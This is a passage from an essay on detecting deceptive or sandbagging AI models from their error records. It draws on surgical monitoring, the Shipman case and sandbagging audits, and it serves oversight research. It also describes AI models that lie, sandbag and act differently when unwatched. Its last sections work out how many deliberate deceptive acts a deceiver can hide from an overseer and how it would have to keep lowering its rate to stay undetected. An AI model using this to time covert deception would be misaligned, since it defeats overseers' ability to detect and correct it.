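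A cautious overseer could test against the highest honest error rate that seems plausible. If that rate is 2.6%, a deceiver with a 3% error rate exceeds it by only 0.4 points, and the fixed test grows to about 37,000 interactions. A more capable deceiver that makes honest mistakes in 1.6% of its interactions could deceive in another 1% without exceeding 2.6%.

St George's Hospital in London had the same difficulty when it suspended heart transplants in September 2000. Newspapers had reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) reviewed all 371 transplants since 1986, in which 79 patients (21%) had died within 30 days. They found the national average surprisingly hard to establish. Published and private estimates ranged from 9% to 12.3%, and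 they used 15%.

They then applied seven tests, including Wald's. Six indicated at some point that the death rate was too high, but only three still did by the end of the series. Poloniecki and colleagues also warn that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate if poor results prompted the decision to test. The same applies to an overseer who starts testing a model because of a suspicious week. The safest course is to test only interactions from after that week.

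### Adjusting for the difficulty of each task

The honest error rate can change even when the agent doesn't. Suppose an honest agent errs on 0.5% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 16% of its tasks are hard, it errs 2% of the time overall. If the share of hard tasks rises to 22%, the overall rate becomes 2.6%, and the overseer will probably condemn the agent.

Surgeons have the same problem, because the best ones often get the sickest patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by giving each patient a separate expected risk. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, with a death rate of 6.6%. They used the first two years of records to estimate how the risk of death depended on a standard score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and similar factors. The estimated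 risk ranged from 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients to 86% for the highest.

Their chart looks for a doubling of the odds of death. If *p* is a patient's expected risk and *R* is the factor by which the odds would rise (here 2), the weights are

death: ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*))

survival: −ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*)

A death in the lowest-risk group adds 0.67 to the case against the surgeon, and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with about an even chance of dying, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

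Without the adjustment, the trainee surgeons looked exceptionally good. Only 2.5% of their patients died, and in March 1995 a chart designed to detect improvement raised a signal. One experienced surgeon looked dangerous by the end of 1994. After the adjustment, both signals disappeared. To check how much this result depended on their risk estimates, Steiner and colleagues re-estimated the risks from 1,000 random resamples of the early data. The trainees' chart stayed within its limits even in the extreme resamples. The experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the upper limit in some of them, so the result for that surgeon was less certain.

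An overseer can treat tasks in the same way. If the deceiver slips once in a hundred interactions on easy and hard tasks alike, the weights are:

| Task | Honest error rate | Deceiver's error rate | An error adds | A clean interaction subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.10 | 0.010 |
| Hard | 10% | 11% | 0.095 | 0.011 |

An honest agent now gathers evidence of honesty on both kinds of task, so a change in the mix can't get the agent judged deceptive. The adjustment also makes deceivers easier to catch. An easy task supplies about twelve times as much evidence as a hard one. When 16% of the tasks are hard, Wald's test needs about 800 interactions to detect a deceiver instead of 2,030. Sorting tasks by difficulty is one of the easiest improvements an overseer could make, provided the difficulty estimates are right.

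Estimates of the honest error rate need plenty of data and regular updating. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to 23,020 bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Each month, they re-estimated the expected risks using data from the previous 11 months. The test found all five cases in which the state had classified a hospital as an outlier for a particular year, and raised one false alarm. The false alarm came in 2002, when the estimates rested on as little as one month of data and were at first unstable, though the timing of a single false alarm may be a coincidence.

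The agent must not be able to influence the difficulty estimate. The standard surgical score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the arteries, although both matter. Steiner and colleagues explain that assessing these factors depends on the surgeon's own judgement, so a surgeon could exaggerate them, even unwittingly, and always appear to do better than predicted. A model that rated the difficulty of its own tasks could do the same, so someone else should rate them.

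### Shipman, Bristol and the doctors who were innocent

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP), murdered patients for more than twenty years before his arrest in 1998. By early 2004, a public inquiry had counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Because a GP's elderly patients often die of natural causes, the murders were hidden among a much larger number of natural deaths, much as a deceiver's deliberate errors are hidden among honest ones.

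Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when Wald's test could have raised an alarm. They applied it to the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, to heart operations on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, and to a team of adult heart surgeons in London. The London surgeons' results did not deviate significantly from what was expected. For Bristol, the alarm could have come after a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. For Shipman, it could have come in 1985 or twelve years later, in 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors used as the baseline.

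Even the earlier date would have been too late for many victims. A woman Shipman killed in January 1986 was the 65th on the inquiry's list. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) points out that the date was also only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs. A later study led by the University of Dundee found that the routine monitoring the inquiry recommended would probably raise an alarm for a murderer like Shipman only after dozens of killings (University of Dundee, *System for monitoring doctors*, 2008).

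Monitoring would also have raised alarms about innocent doctors. For the inquiry, a team at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs for the years 1993 to 1999. The charts flagged Shipman and 11 others. At the same rate, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would flag nearly 300 doctors besides Shipman.

Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, examined five of the 11 GPs. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients had died at between 1.45 and 2.39 times the county's average rate. Two experienced GPs reviewed the records of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor practice. The rates were most likely high because these doctors had many nursing-home residents on their lists. More than a third of their patients' deaths were in nursing homes or other private institutions, compared with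 about a tenth nationally. The study is not conclusive, because it covered only five doctors and the reviewers knew whom they were investigating, but other investigations reached the same explanation.

The alarms could not distinguish Shipman from a doctor whose patient list included a nursing home. A CUSUM chart can show that more patients died than expected, but not why. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts only to decide where to look, then investigating cautiously in several stages. Billett and colleagues found their investigation slow and costly, even though they examined only one year for each doctor. At first, 39 of the deaths looked more suspicious than the rest because neither reviewer would have signed the death certificate, but this turned out to be due to poor record-keeping.

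Adjusting for nursing homes would have prevented many of the false alarms, but it could also hide real harm. Billett and colleagues note that care in nursing homes can be poor and that nobody had established how many deaths to expect there. Similarly, if an overseer excuses a model's errors on one kind of task because models always do badly at it, a deceiver whose errors are mainly on those tasks will be excused too.

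Some differences between honest agents will remain after any adjustment. Death rates among the GPs' patients varied more than thirtyfold even after the Imperial team had adjusted for age, so the team added an allowance for the variation it couldn't explain. Such variation limits how accurately a test can separate honest agents from deceivers. Suppose the long-run error rates of honest agents average 2% and those of deceivers average 3%. If the standard deviation within each group is more than about 0.2 percentage points, no amount of data will bring both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate down to 1%.

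### Errors that come in clusters

Even with the right rates, the overseer can go wrong by treating related errors as independent. If a model misreads a file at the start of a conversation and repeats the mistake in ten answers, those ten errors provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation *ρ* between two interactions in the same conversation. If each conversation has *m* interactions, clustering multiplies the variance of the error count by

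1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 interactions per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The number of interactions needed grows by the same factor, from 5,200 to about 25,000, spread over 1,250 conversations.

An overseer who ignored the clustering and stopped at 5,200 would condemn about 14% of honest agents and clear about 14% of deceivers, instead of 1% of each. Wald's test would do worse, because a single bad conversation can move the sum a long way towards the upper limit. By a rough calculation, an overseer using it would condemn about a quarter of honest agents.

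The example correlation of 0.2 may be close to what happens in practice. In the consulting tasks, Xu and colleagues report a standard error of 4.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deception rate over 20 runs. Each run had at least 14 attempts, so if attempts were independent, the standard error would be no more than about 2.6 points. The variance is about three times what it would be if attempts were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 within a run. This estimate comes from 20 runs of judged deception under pressure, so honest mistakes in ordinary use could cluster more or less. Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and then fabricates information unless the manager corrects it.

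Errors can also cluster across conversations. *AgentDecept* draws its 477 tests from only 257 original tasks and warns against counting them as independent requests. A model that struggles with one version of a task may well struggle with the others.

If most of the effort goes into checking, the overseer can avoid most of the problem by checking one randomly chosen interaction from each of 5,200 conversations instead of all 20 from each of 1,250. This requires about a fifth as many checks, and a popular service has more than enough conversations. This method doesn't help when a single cause affects many conversations at once, such as a broken search tool that gives every copy of a model the same wrong answer for a day.

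### No model is certified honest

Richard Baker's 2001 report on Shipman shows how well a good comparison group can work. He compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local GPs, whom he could rely on for comparison because hardly any doctors murder their patients. For patients aged 65 and over, he estimated 224 excess deaths. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group a year later.

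An overseer of AI models has no such group. The obvious comparisons are an earlier version of the same model or a sibling trained in a similar way, but the training that made one model deceptive could have done the same to the other. If the comparison model also deceives once in a hundred interactions, both err 3% of the time and no test will find a difference. If it deceives half as often, the apparent honest error rate is 2.5%, and the fixed test needs about 23,000 interactions instead of 5,200.

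Comparing each new version only with the last one can also miss a gradual rise in the slip rate. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version, detecting the change in any one comparison takes hundreds of thousands of interactions. After ten versions, the deceiver has its full excess of one percentage point, and no single comparison may have looked suspicious. Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of surgical charts that keep updating the expected death rate from recent results, because a gradual decline in performance can go unnoticed.

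A much older and weaker model is easier to trust as a baseline, since it may lack the ability to deceive strategically, but it also makes more honest mistakes. If it errs in 4% of interactions, a newer, deceptive model with a 3% error rate falls below the baseline and appears honest. To correct for the difference in ability, the overseer would need to know how often the newer model would err if it were honest, which is what the comparison was meant to estimate.

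An overseer can find human workers who are very probably honest, but they make different mistakes than a model does, and on different tasks, so their error rate is weak evidence about the model's. The overseer could instead compare the model's errors on tasks where deception would benefit it with its errors on equally hard tasks where deception would not.

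## Which features of an error point to deception

An overseer can reach a verdict faster by sorting errors into kinds that honest agents and deceivers produce in different proportions, because this gives more information than counting errors. For example, the overseer can compare errors on tasks where deception would benefit the agent with errors on tasks where it wouldn't. Suspicion scores also give more information than a count.

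Suppose that errors of kind *i* occur in a share *hᵢ* of an honest agent's interactions and a share *dᵢ* of a deceiver's, and count clean interactions as one more kind. The average weight of evidence per interaction is then

D = Σ *dᵢ* ln(*dᵢ*/*hᵢ*)

If the overseer knows the rates, sorting errors by kind never lowers D, and it raises D whenever some kinds have a higher likelihood ratio than others. Sorting by day of the week would probably not raise D, because there is no reason to expect slips to be more common on particular days. A feature is useful if nearly all slips have it and few honest mistakes do.

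### Errors that serve an aim

A deceiver's errors should tend to help it get what it wants. Suppose an overseer suspects that an agent wants less supervision. Wrongly reporting that its work passed a safety check would serve that aim, while getting a historical date wrong would not. Some honest mistakes will also serve the aim by chance.

If every slip in the running example serves the aim, and so do half of the honest mistakes, an honest agent makes errors that serve the aim in 1% of interactions and a deceiver makes them in 2%. Each such error therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. Both agents make other errors in 1% of interactions, so those errors are not evidence. Counting only the errors that serve the aim, instead of all errors, raises the average evidence from 0.0022 to 0.0039 nats per interaction. Wald's sequential test then catches a deceiver after about 1,150 interactions instead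 of 2,030.

If a share *q* of honest mistakes serves the aim, the likelihood ratio of an error that serves it is 1 + *s*/(*qh*), where *h* is again the honest error rate and *s* the excess:

| Honest mistakes that serve the aim | Likelihood ratio of an error that serves it | Average length of Wald's test for a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 2,030 |
| Half | 2 | 1,150 |
| A quarter | 3 | 690 |
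| A tenth | 6 | 390 |

The lengths ignore overshoot, which would add roughly a sixth to the last row. Sorting errors has the same effect as lowering the honest error rate. In the last row, only 0.2% of an honest agent's interactions contain an error that counts against it, so the fixed test needs 1,300 interactions instead of 5,200.

These gains depend on *q*, the share of honest mistakes that serve the aim, and honest mistakes may lean in one direction. A model that learned to please its users will often err towards what they want to hear. The model that wrote 48 for the area of a triangle was repeating an answer that had earned it reward. If the overseer assumes that *q* is a tenth when it is really half, Wald's test will classify about 96% of honest agents as deceptive.

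The overseer must also name the suspected aim before reading the errors. Suppose an honest agent has made 20 errors, and each of 50 conceivable aims has a 50% chance of fitting any given error. If the aims are unrelated, the chance that at least one fits 15 or more of the errors is about 65%. Such a pattern would multiply the odds of deception by about ten if the overseer had named that aim in advance, but it is very weak evidence if the overseer picked the aim because it fitted.

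*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that came after the errors. The researchers had trained a harmless model, Baobab, only to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. They used an AI agent to review how Baobab had answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy was 49.9%, and the agent suggested that it had aimed for almost exactly half to look neither too weak nor too strong.

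If the overseer names the wrong aim in advance, the test can miss deceivers instead. When the deceiver wants something else and only half of its slips fit the named aim, the test in the second row of the table clears about 36% of deceivers. An overseer who can't settle on one aim could list ten in advance and split the stake between them, as with unknown error rates. This takes another 2.3 nats of evidence, or about 590 more interactions if half of honest mistakes fit each aim. The overseer could also choose an aim based on one batch of errors and test it on a fresh batch.

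### A test for both direction and contradiction

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception on questions that give a model no obvious reason to lie. Each question lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order, then asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In one version the chain is complete, so the answer is yes, and in another a link is missing, so the answer is no. The researchers tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each version and length.

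Their "deceptive intention score" measures whether a model's errors lean in one direction:

score = ln(P("yes" if the chain is complete) / P("no" if the chain is broken))

The two versions should be about equally hard, so a model that errs at random should score near zero. A positive score means the model tends to report links that don't exist, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication, and a negative score means it tends to miss real ones, which they call concealment. They also ask each question in reverse ("cannot contact") and average the two scores, which cancels any general tendency to answer "yes".

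Their "deceptive behavior score" measures how often the model contradicts what it seems to believe. After a question about a broken chain, they ask a shorter one in the same conversation that depends on the same missing link. The score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. They take the short answer as the model's belief because people are more likely to answer simple questions truthfully.

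For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer. Across models, the size of the lean and the rate of contradiction had a rank correlation above 0.7. The lean was also consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini leaned towards concealment at every length, while the other three models in the closest analysis leaned towards fabrication. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough alone, because a consistent hallucination can produce a lean and a lack of ability can produce contradictions. They consider high values on both strong evidence of deception.

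But an honest model could also score highly on both. Suppose it can follow a chain of ten people but loses track at forty, where it guesses "connected" 80% of the time. It then gets 80% of the complete long chains right and 20% of the broken ones, which gives an intention score of ln 4, or about 1.4. On broken chains, it gets 80% of the long questions wrong and nearly all the short ones right, which gives a behavior score of about 0.8 out of a possible 1. A habit of guessing "connected" on hard questions would explain both scores and why they rise with length.

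The model's aim is also difficult to establish here. Wu and colleagues infer a hidden preference for completing chains from the errors themselves, and it is unclear what a model would gain by connecting fictional people. Their results show that models make lopsided errors on questions they can partly answer. To count this as evidence of deception, we would need to know how often honest models make the same kind of errors.

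### Errors on points the model gets right elsewhere

A deceiver that lies about a fact usually knows the fact, while an honest model that gets it wrong often doesn't. The overseer can therefore ask about the same point in a setting where the model has no reason to lie. Suppose a deceiver always answers correctly there after a lie, and an honest model does so after half of its mistakes. An error followed by a correct answer in that setting then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of deception.

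An error that serves the suspected aim and concerns a point the model gets right elsewhere can be stronger evidence than an error with only one of these features. Suppose half of honest mistakes serve the aim, and the model gets the point right elsewhere in half of those and half of the rest. Then only a quarter of honest mistakes have both features, an error with both has a likelihood ratio of 3, and Wald's test takes about 690 interactions. But the features may be correlated. For example, a model that flatters its users will often say something pleasing that it would correct in a neutral conversation. If every honest mistake with one feature also has the other, checking for the second adds nothing, and the test still takes 1,150 interactions.

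Researchers at Anthropic separated lies from mistakes by checking whether the model knew the right answer. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In one of their five settings, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same multiple-choice questions in two versions, one neutral and one implying that the user meant to do harm, for example by stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and wrongly in the harmful one.

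The model may be giving wrong answers to avoid helping someone dangerous. It often refused such questions outright, so the researchers forced its reply to begin with an opening bracket, which left it little choice but to pick an option. The filter could also let in some honest mistakes. If the model can only guess between two options, and guesses afresh when the wording changes, it will be right the first time and wrong the second about a quarter of the time.

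A model's actions can also show that it understands something it denies knowing about. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. When asked how to spot somebody who is pretending to follow a conversation, the model obeyed a coded instruction to write its answer as a stream of live news updates. It could not have done this without understanding the instruction, so ignorance of the cipher does not explain its denials. But the model was trained directly to make these denials, so they may be only a habit.

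Their hardest case to interpret is a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that they trained to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model when given a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They count the model as lying about a question if it answers correctly at least 75% of the time with the password and at least 20 percentage points less often without it. But they acknowledge that without the password, the model may believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief.

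In one experiment, researchers had a model continue the conversation after its own solution by writing the user's next message. The imagined user called the solution wrong 77% of the time when it was wrong and 40% of the time when it was correct, so this response was only about 1.9 times as likely after a wrong solution. Such a response is evidence that the solution is wrong, but it doesn't show that the model knew this when it wrote the solution. The model may have noticed the mistake only afterward, as an honest student might when rereading an exam paper.

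Wang and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. Training the model on general examples of honesty, with no mathematics problems from the test, improved the answers it gave without the password. They argue that the model must already have had the ability, because such examples could not have taught it the missing facts. They are right, but an honest model might also do better after training that made it more careful.

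### Why honest models are inconsistent

Honest models often get the same point right in one place and wrong in another. Their answers are partly random and depend on wording and length. Some are also guesses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the same person's birthday. A prompt may also change a model's beliefs, as with Gemini and Qwen.

Suppose an honest model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, at random. If the overseer asks again after each wrong answer, the second answer will be right 70% of the time. So 70% of the model's honest mistakes on this question would seem to contradict its own knowledge. Such a contradiction would be much stronger evidence of deception on a question that the model otherwise always answers correctly.

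The overseer therefore has to compare how often the model is right in a neutral setting with how often it is right when a wrong answer would serve the suspected aim, instead of judging single answers. If the model is right about 70% of the time in both settings, it is just unreliable. If it is right 95% of the time in the neutral setting and 40% of the time in the other, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A difference this large shows up within a few dozen runs. Telling 75% from 55%, which is about the smallest drop that Wang and colleagues count as lying, takes about 240 runs in each setting at the usual 1% error rates.

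### Errors that depend on oversight

The most important circumstance is whether the model expects anyone to check its work, because a deceiver has a reason to make fewer errors when it does. An overseer can test for this by restoring the exact context in which the model acted, changing one detail and running it again thousands of times, which is impossible with a human suspect.

Some AI safety researchers think this makes it possible to build a strong case from one suspicious error. Suppose a model reviews some code and doesn't report a flaw that would weaken the security of an important computer system. It may have missed the flaw, or it may have deliberately not reported it. The overseer can first check whether the model finds similar flaws in other code. If it does, the overseer can vary what the code is for, and then how closely the model thinks humans will inspect it. The overseer can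 also see whether models from different developers miss the same flaw, which would suggest that the flaw is just hard to find.

The overseer can use each result to design the next experiment. If the model misses more flaws when it expects no inspection, the overseer can look for the cues that cause this and use them to elicit more errors. An overseer who began with weak evidence can then document a detailed pattern of behaviour.

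Smith and colleagues propose similar experiments to tell strategic deception from a conditioned response. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Its errors depend strongly on a cue that should not matter, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The overseer should therefore choose cues that change whether deception would benefit the model, and check whether the errors change too.

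### How many runs a comparison takes

Comparing a model with itself removes the need for an honest error rate from outside. But the overseer now has to measure two rates, and chance affects both. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the error rates in the two conditions and *p* is their average, the number of runs in each condition is

*n* = 2.33² × (√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)))² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

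An overseer needs about 10,500 runs in each condition, or 21,000 in total, to distinguish a model that errs in 2% of runs under both conditions from one whose error rate rises from 2% to 3% when it thinks nobody is watching. The figure of 10,500 is slightly more than the 9,500 for a comparison with an honest agent, because the formula also allows for an honest model that errs 2.5% of the time in both conditions. The overseer can reduce the effort by choosing tasks with an answer key, so that a computer can do the checking.

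Running the same tasks in both conditions, as matched pairs, can reduce the number further. If the model errs in both runs of a task, the task is probably too hard for it, and the overseer can ignore that pair. About 6,500 tasks, each run twice, are enough if half of the honest mistakes recur in the other condition, and about 3,000 if 90% recur.

Finding situations in which the deceiver slips more often helps much more. Suppose the overseer finds variations on a suspicious error that make the model slip in 10% of unwatched runs instead of 1%. The comparison is then between 2% and 12%, which takes only about 280 runs in each condition. This is the main statistical argument for following up a single error instead of sampling at random. As with a test prompted by a suspicious week, only new runs should count.

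Other researchers doubt that overseers could resolve most suspicious cases this way. They expect ordinary monitoring to flag possible deception far more often than anyone could investigate. Even after many reruns, it might remain unclear whether the model was incompetent, had started playing a deceptive character because of something in the context, or was following a long-term plan. Current models readily confess to lies they haven't told, so a confession wouldn't show which explanation was right.

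The numbers support the first part of this objection. An honest model makes 20,000 recorded errors in a million interactions. If the overseer investigated all of them with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would mistake about 200 honest errors for deception. It could reduce that number by investigating only errors that serve the suspected aim and concern points the model gets right elsewhere. If a tenth of honest errors meet the first condition and half of those meet the second, 1,000 errors remain, and about ten would give false alarms. The overseer could also lower the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 by using about 70% more runs per investigation.

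The second part of the objection matters less for some decisions. If a model reliably weakens security when it thinks nobody is checking, its developer has good reason to stop using it for that work, whether the cause is a plan or a role it has picked up from fiction. But the cause matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a model playing a role might stop when the context changes, while one with a plan might deceive in very different situations.

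### Honest models react to irrelevant cues

Comparing watched and unwatched runs assumes that an honest model would err equally often in both, which may be wrong. A note saying that an expert will review the work might make an honest model more careful, and almost any change to a prompt can move the error rate a little. If harmless changes in wording shift the difference between two conditions by more than about 0.2 percentage points on average, they limit detection in the same way as unexplained differences between honest agents, and repeating the same pair of prompts can't remove that limit. The overseer would have to use many wordings of the cue and compare them with many irrelevant notes of similar length.

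Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an auditing game that shows how serious this problem can be. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless a password was present. A blue team then tried to work out which ones did so, and could compare the five with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model it knew to be harmless.

In a trial game, two of the five models were sandbagging. The blue team caught one because it made errors that looked intentional, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The red team had trained that model on the output of a model told to make mistakes. The other sandbagger had learned to imitate the real mistakes of weaker models, and the blue team gave it only a 49% probability of sandbagging.

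The blue team also asked the models whether their previous answers were correct. The sandbaggers sometimes corrected themselves, but the harmless models did so in much the same way. The team then asked whether they were being deceptive, and the sandbaggers were no more likely than the harmless models to say yes.

Changing the system prompt seemed more promising at first. When the blue team told the less obvious sandbagger that it was a "helpful, harmless and honest language model", its score on difficult science questions rose by ten percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, but it didn't reappear consistently when the team repeated the test. Several other apparent effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

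The final game was harder because the red team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The blue team spent up to 160 hours on the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. It had relied mainly on prompts that might reveal hidden ability, but many of these raised the scores of harmless models just as much. Even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could have this effect. Sixteen such prompts, five models and up to five tests per model allow more than 300 comparisons, which would produce more than a dozen apparent effects by chance at the 5% significance level.

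One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better than the reference, and became suspicious when it didn't. The team put a 95% probability on Yew sandbagging, although Yew was essentially the same model as the one it trusted. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have exaggerated. The only model the team recommended as safe to deploy was Cedar, which was sandbagging on several of the tests.

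In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then measured how much the model improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team changed its mind and correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. But Baobab, which was harmless, gained ten points on the science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. The team finished with two correct out of five. It ran out of time to apply the method to every model and test, and Taylor and colleagues think the method would probably have caught the remaining sandbagger too.

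Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such methods fail. The red team had also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they may have had no aim of their own and no clear awareness of what they were doing. A real deceiver might react more strongly to questions about its honesty or to cues about oversight, but it might also be better at hiding the reaction.

For developers who mainly need to know what a model can do, Taylor and colleagues recommend training it on correct solutions before testing it. In their experiments, training on a single solution restored each sandbagger's full performance on the test that solution came from. The training also improved some harmless models that had been underperforming, so a developer could measure ability better without deciding whether the earlier errors were deliberate.

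## A deceiver who keeps its error rate close to the honest one

The deceiver in the running example slips once in a hundred interactions, however long its record grows, as an agent would if it couldn't help slipping. An agent that chooses when to deceive could do so less and less often, and the evidence would then accumulate very differently.

An involuntary slip is a failure of concealment, such as when a model that denies understanding a cipher obeys a coded instruction. If such slips happen at a fixed rate, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of interactions, so a patient overseer always catches the deceiver eventually, even if slips are very rare. But if the honest error rate is 2% and the deceiver slips once in ten thousand interactions, a fixed-length test needs about 42 million interactions to catch it.

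A chosen act is one the deceiver wants to commit, such as leaving a weakness in a piece of code. The deceiver can let most opportunities for such acts pass. The number it can commit without being detected depends on how much the number of honest mistakes varies by chance.

### The square-root limit

Suppose a deceiver makes honest mistakes and also commits *k* deceptive acts at random points among *n* interactions, and the overseer records each of these acts as an error. The excess error rate *s* is then *k*/*n*.

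An overseer who ignored the record and condemned 1% of agents at random would have a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 99%. Any such random rule has rates that sum to 1, so a record is useful only if it lets the overseer bring the sum below 1. Three facts limit how far the sum can fall:

1. For the best possible test, the sum of the two rates is 1 − *V*. Here *V* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that a deceiver and an honest agent produce a record of any given kind.
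2. Pinsker's inequality states that *V* is at most √(*nD*/2), where *D* is the relative entropy per interaction.
3. For a small excess, *D* is about *s*²/(2*h*(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the honest error rate.

Putting these together gives

*V* ≤ *k* / (2√(*nh*(1 − *h*)))

To keep the sum of the error rates at 1 − ε or more, it is therefore enough that

*k* ≤ 2ε√(*nh*(1 − *h*))

The square root on the right is the standard deviation of the number of honest mistakes. If the sum must stay at 0.9 or more, ε is 0.1, and the number of deceptive acts can be at most a fifth of that standard deviation. In a million interactions, an honest agent makes 20,000 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 140, so the deceiver can commit 28 deceptive acts.

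| Checked interactions | Honest mistakes | Involuntary slips at 1% | Evidence from those slips (nats) | Chosen acts that can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 22 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 28 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 220,000 | 280 |

A deceiver can hide only ten times as many acts in a record a hundred times as long. In every row, the chosen acts supply about 0.02 nats of evidence in total, a twentieth of what one recorded error adds in the running example. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, no test could catch more than 11% of these deceivers, and if the counts follow bell curves, the best test would catch fewer than 2%.

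The overseer can reliably catch a deceiver that goes far beyond this limit. With about 650 acts in a million interactions, the fixed test reaches its usual error rates of 1%. Between 28 and 650 acts, the overseer may catch the deceiver, but not reliably.

The deceiver also can't keep to a constant rate of 28 acts per million, because the fixed test would catch it after about 540 million interactions. To stay hidden, it has to keep lowering the rate. If *sₜ* is the excess at interaction *t*, the total evidence is roughly the sum of *sₜ*²/(2*h*(1 − *h*)). If the sum of the squares is finite, the evidence stays bounded, even if the number of acts grows without limit. A rate that falls as 1/√*t* would let the number of acts grow as the square root of the number of interactions, but it is slightly too high, because the squares then fall as 1/*t* and their sum grows slowly without limit. A deceiver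 that doesn't know how long the overseer will watch must therefore stay somewhat below the square-root limit.

A deceiver that chooses when to deceive may also slip involuntarily. If it does, the slips will eventually expose it, however carefully it limits its deliberate deceptions.

### What the overseer can do to lower the limit

The *n* in the formula is the number of checked interactions. If the overseer checks a random 5,200 out of a million interactions, the deceiver can hide about 390 deceptive acts in the million. Checking 100,000 reduces this to about 90, and checking all of them reduces it to 28.

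Pooling the records of many copies helps in the same way. Suppose a thousand copies of a model have a thousand interactions each, and each commits as many deceptive acts as it could hide in its own record, about 0.9 per copy. Together they commit 885 acts in a million interactions, which puts the pooled error count more than six standard deviations above the honest average. The copies can stay hidden only if their combined acts are few enough to hide in the pooled record.

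A deceiver can also hide fewer deceptive acts when the honest error rate is lower. At an honest error rate of 0.2%, it can hide about 9 in a million interactions. At a rate of zero, any such act proves deception, so the deceiver must keep its total chance of committing even one to 10% or less, however long the record.

### Origins in covert communication

The square-root limit comes from research on hiding radio messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Encryption doesn't help, because an encrypted message still arouses suspicion. But Willie's receiver picks up random noise, and a weak enough signal looks like more noise.

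Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel while keeping the sum of Willie's error rates as close to 1 as she chooses. She and Bob need a shared secret codebook, and she needs to know a lower limit on the noise at Willie's receiver. Her average power has to fall in proportion to 1/√*n*. If she tries to send a number of bits that grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases, either Willie detects her almost without error or Bob can't reliably decode the message.

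The proof uses the same steps as the calculation for the deceiver, with Willie's noise in place of honest mistakes and Alice's power in place of the excess error rate. Relative entropy again depends on the square of a small signal, because the first-order term vanishes. The same square-root law appears in steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, where a sender can safely change about √*n* of a file's *n* symbols.

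Later researchers showed that the law doesn't depend on the details of the radio channel. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extended it from bell-shaped noise to many other distributions. The version closest to the running example covers channels with a finite set of possible outputs, such as "error" and "clean".

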